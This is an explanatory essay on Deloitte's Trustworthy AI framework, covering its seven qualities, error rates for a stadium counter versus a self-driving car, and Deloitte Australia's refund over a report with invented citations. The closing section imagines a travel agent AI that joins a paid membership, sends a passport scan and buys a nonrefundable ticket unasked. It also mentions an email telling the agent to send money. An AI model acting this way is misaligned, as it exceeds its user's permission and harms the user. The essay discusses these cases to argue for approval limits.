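Companies have since been much keener to appoint chief AI officers. HRD's *Blending strategy, technology and ethics* cites a 2025 index from Amazon Web Services, which sells AI and computing services. In that index, 60% of organisations had already appointed a chief AI officer and another 26% planned to do so by 2026. The samples differ too much to compare the 60% directly with Deloitte's 26% for chief ethics officers, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that companies prioritise hiring leaders to spread AI over hiring leaders to question it.

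The two roles can overlap. Nover reports in *Everyone has a chief AI officer now* that some chief AI officers see themselves as evangelists for the technology, while others work closely with their company's ethics, risk, compliance and legal staff. A firm could technically follow Ammanath's advice by adding ethics to a chief AI officer's duties. But if that officer's bonus depends on how many departments adopt AI, the officer has the same conflict as the clinic manager, at a more senior level.

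## Choosing what to check with the Trustworthy AI framework

Whoever a firm puts in charge of ethics still needs to know what to look for. Ammanath provides a list in her book *Trustworthy AI*, but not in her four practices. Wiley published the book, a 224-page guide for managers, in March 2022, four months after the article.

Deloitte's AI Institute announced the Trustworthy AI framework with six qualities for judging an AI system. The framework had seven by the time Ammanath described it in the ZDNET interview *How Deloitte navigates ethics in the AI-driven workforce*. Ammanath covers the seven in nine chapters because she treats transparency separately from explainability and safety separately from security.

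Business readers seem to like the book. getAbstract, which sells summaries of business books, rates it 8 out of 10 and calls it analytical and well structured. It also says Ammanath avoids jargon and gives practical strategies in every chapter. A search found no scholarly reviews, though some may exist.

### The seven qualities

The definitions here follow Deloitte's first report on ethics and trust in technology. Most of the examples come from the book's chapter openings, which the learning platform O'Reilly has put online. In them, Ammanath describes a series of AI problems at a fictional manufacturer called BAM Inc.

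- **Transparent and explainable.** People know how a firm uses the system, and they can understand and inspect its decisions. In *Transparent*, a plant manager gets warnings from a monitoring system that nobody has properly explained to him. Some were false alarms, so he ignores one saying that a machine will fail within hours.
- **Fair and impartial.** The system aims for equitable access and results. In *Fair and Impartial*, the head of human resources runs an old AI system on a pile of job applications, and it picks almost only men.
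- **Robust and reliable.** The system gives accurate and consistent results, and recovers quickly when something goes wrong. In an excerpt on reliability, Ammanath imagines a delivery robot that has never come across a railway line. It confidently takes the tracks for a new kind of footpath and follows them.
- **Safe and secure.** The system doesn't cause physical, emotional, environmental or digital harm, and criminals can't corrupt it. In *Safe*, a team has tuned a factory system for speed and nothing else.
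- **Responsible.** The firm builds and runs the system in a socially responsible way, which includes asking whether to release it at all. In *Responsible*, an executive finds a proposal on a whiteboard to assess customers' personalities from their searches and social media.
- **Accountable.** Policies settle who answers for decisions that people make with the technology or leave to it. In Chief Executive's *Who Is Accountable When AI Fails?*, Ammanath describes how BAM starts paying nearly 15% more per ton for raw materials after adopting AI purchasing software. The head of purchasing can't say who is responsible.
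- **Private.** The firm uses and stores people's data only for the purpose and period it has stated, and they can choose whether to share it.

Ammanath points out that discussions of AI ethics usually centre on bias, so the list is useful as a reminder of the other six qualities. A team working on the invented clinic program might check carefully that it treats poor patients fairly but never ask whether patients know they have a score. The team could also use the seven qualities as the checklist of values when it lists possible harms.

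The qualities can conflict, though. Deloitte's *Trustworthy AI in practice*, a web page for clients, warns that a model whose workings are easy to see may be less accurate. The clinic firm may need data on patients' incomes to check that its program is fair to poor people, but collecting that data takes away some of the patients' privacy. The list doesn't determine which quality should take priority.

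### From the list to a method

The book's chapter *Trustworthy AI in Practice* starts from the point that an AI tool that is trustworthy in one use may not be in another. The first step is therefore to identify which qualities matter for the use at hand, and the second is to build them in through people, processes and technologies.

The web page gives more detail on these three. Under people, a firm defines who has a say in the system and trains them for that role. Under processes, it agrees what the AI is for, identifies the risks, finds the gaps in its existing controls and validates the model's performance. Under technologies, it uses software to monitor the AI and examine models whose workings are hard to see.

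For the clinic program, the firm might pick out fairness, privacy and reliability in the first step. To build in fairness, it could train its support staff to recognise complaints that suggest a biased score. It could also repeat its pre-launch test of double-booking rates on every new version. Software could track those rates every day and alert a named person if they diverged.

How often to check a model depends on the risk. Ammanath suggests that a firm might run daily tests on a high-risk model that changes regularly, with a person verifying the results, and less frequent tests on a low-priority model that changes slowly. She also recommends watching for drift, when a model becomes less accurate because the world has changed since it was trained. If a city moved its bus routes, for example, the clinic program's old records would become a poor guide to who will miss an appointment.

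### The stadium and the self-driving car

Ammanath's example shows why a firm should start with how it will use an AI system. One company puts an AI that detects people into a self-driving car to help it avoid pedestrians. Another uses the same AI at a sports stadium to count visits to the food stands during a game. Accuracy matters far more in the car, and she concludes that no single set of rules can suit every AI system.

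Suppose the AI misses 1 person in 100. If 20,000 people visit the stands, it counts 19,800, and the caterer orders slightly too little food next time. The stadium can correct the count by adding about 1%, as long as the error rate stays steady.

Now suppose that 1,000 self-driving cars each meet 20 pedestrians a day whom they would hit if they failed to detect them. At the same error rate, the cars would hit 200 people a day. Even if the AI missed only 1 person in a million, which is ten thousand times better, they would still hit about seven people a year. (A real car gets several chances to spot each pedestrian, so a "miss" here means that every chance failed.)

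Errors can also cancel out at the stadium. If the AI misses 200 visitors but mistakes 200 shadows for people, the total is still right. Errors don't cancel out this way in a car, because braking for a shadow doesn't make up for missing a pedestrian, and the sudden braking may cause a crash.

Ammanath also warns that a model with good average performance may still make occasional errors with serious consequences. IEEE SMC (2026), an engineering society, gives the example of a car that recognises pedestrians in normal conditions but fails in heavy rain. Suppose the car misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in good weather and 1 in 20 in heavy rain, and that 2% of encounters happen in heavy rain. Overall it misses about 1 in 500, but about half of those misses happen in heavy rain. The carmaker would need a separate error limit for heavy rain, and might have to keep the cars parked during storms.

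The use also affects which qualities matter most. Counting people at food stands is unlikely to injure anyone, but it means filming thousands of people who may not know about it, so privacy and transparency are probably more important than accuracy.

Ammanath is right that the answer depends on the use, but her method leaves the firm to decide which qualities are relevant and how many errors are too many. A manager who gets a bonus for launching the product could decide that privacy doesn't matter at a stadium. It would be safer for someone outside the product team to make these choices and write down the reasons.

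### Deloitte Australia's refund

A firm can also fail to apply a good list. Deloitte's Australian firm was already offering the Trustworthy AI framework to clients before it had problems with its own use of AI in 2025. Deloitte's national firms are legally separate, and nothing suggests that Ammanath was involved.

In July 2025 an Australian government department published a 237-page report by Deloitte Australia on the computer system behind automated welfare penalties. According to Associated Press (2025), the report contained references to research papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors. The first he noticed was a book that a colleague had supposedly written on a subject outside her field.

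According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, Deloitte replaced the report with a version that disclosed the use of generative AI. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte also refunded more than A$97,000, a little over a fifth of the contract's value of about A$440,000. Deloitte said that the corrections did not affect its findings, and the department kept the recommendations. Rudge was less convinced. In HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, he says that the new version replaced single fake references with several real ones, which suggests that the original claims weren't based on particular evidence.

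In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte explained how the errors got in. The client had agreed to the use of an AI tool to help analyse computer code. Near the end of the project, the team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Ammanath's method should catch this kind of change of use. A language model asked to complete a citation may invent the missing details, and a reader can't spot a plausible fake without looking it up.

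The report failed on reliability, and Deloitte's handling of it failed on transparency. In the letter, Deloitte claimed that its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, knew the cause of the errors. The department replied that Deloitte had never told it that generative AI was the cause. According to HRD, Deloitte then corrected its statement, and the department said Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

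Deloitte's accounts of the checking differ too. In the September letter, it said that staff trained in responsible use had reviewed the AI's output but missed some errors. In an October apology to the client, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility, saying that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm needs a better process if staff followed the existing one and it failed, or a way to make the process harder to skip if they skipped it. The later account is probably more reliable, since Deloitte had had longer to investigate and was admitting more fault.

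The bad report shows that a firm can have a framework, a disclosure policy and staff training without anyone checking that the books in the footnotes exist, though one report doesn't show how often Deloitte makes such mistakes. In December 2025 the finance department was reviewing Deloitte Australia's place on the list of approved government suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

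### From AI to blockchain

Ammanath's article is about emerging technology in general, while her book is only about AI. Deloitte has a separate Technology Trust Ethics framework that applies the same seven qualities to other technologies, including virtual reality, robots, quantum computers and blockchain. It divides the seven into 26 narrower qualities, such as "auditable", "inclusive" and "predictable". Two of the 26, "value adding" and "adaptable", came from interviews with industry leaders.

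In the same report, Deloitte admits that principles made for AI transfer badly to blockchain, a shared record whose entries nobody can erase. One respondent was an executive at a major blockchain developer that loosely applied its AI principles to its blockchain products. If someone put illegal material on the blockchain, the company couldn't remove it, so it couldn't uphold a principle such as user safety. The executive recognised the problem but had no solution.

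Deloitte concludes that a firm can't simply carry principles over from one technology to another, but a few pages later it offers one framework for all of them. These positions are compatible if the framework's seven qualities are only headings, under which each technology gets its own rules. That reading fits Deloitte's description of its list as a starting point.

Blockchain is hard to reconcile with the framework's privacy heading, because Deloitte's definition rules out storing data for longer than the firm has stated, and a blockchain keeps everything. A firm could store personal details in an ordinary database and put only a reference to them on the blockchain, but it would have to decide this before launch. The Collingridge dilemma is unusually severe here because the record cannot be fixed later, even at great expense.

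### AI agents that use people's accounts

AI agents pose a different problem. Suppose a traveller gives an agent access to their email and bank card and asks it to book a cheap trip to a conference. The agent finds a discount for members, signs the traveller up for a paid membership, sends the airline a passport scan from an old email and buys a nonrefundable ticket.

Most of the seven qualities apply to this agent. Reliability means getting the dates right, and security means ignoring a criminal's email that tells the agent to send money. Privacy covers the passport scan. Transparency matters to the hotel clerk, who may be writing to a machine, much as it does to the telephone customer in Ammanath's example.

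The list is less clear about what an agent may do without asking. The traveller asked for a cheap trip, and it is hard to say whether that included joining a membership scheme. A rule on this could belong under "safe", "responsible" or "accountable", so the people in charge of each might leave it to the others. In the book's first chapter, Ammanath describes AI as "accomplishing only what it is designed to do". That description doesn't help much in setting limits for an agent, because its makers designed it to choose its own steps. Deloitte Australia's staff had a similar problem with limits when they went from using AI on code to using it on citations.

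On its web page for clients, Deloitte distinguishes between AI that advises and AI that acts. AI that highlights key terms in a contract may need little oversight if an accountant still reads the contract in full. If the AI authorises payments, the company's audit committee may need to look more closely at who has the right to decide and how managers monitor the system. This advice is for a company's financial controls, so it doesn't directly apply to a traveller, who has no audit committee.

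IEEE SMC lists keeping a human in the loop as one of four pillars of trustworthy AI for safety-critical systems, alongside explainability, robust detection and the detection of anomalies and bias. Deloitte's seven headings don't include human approval, but they probably should for agents. The travel agent could be required to ask the traveller before it spends more than $50, sends an identity document or does anything the traveller can't undo.

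Accountability is also harder to assign. BAM's purchasing software only recommended what to buy, yet the blame could have fallen on the vendor, the data scientists, the purchasing team or the finance chief who approved it. In her article for Chief Executive, Ammanath suggests that firms may do better to ask who can fix the problem than who is to blame. That works inside a company, which can tell its own staff to fix a mistake. But only the airline, which did nothing wrong, can cancel the traveller's unwanted ticket.
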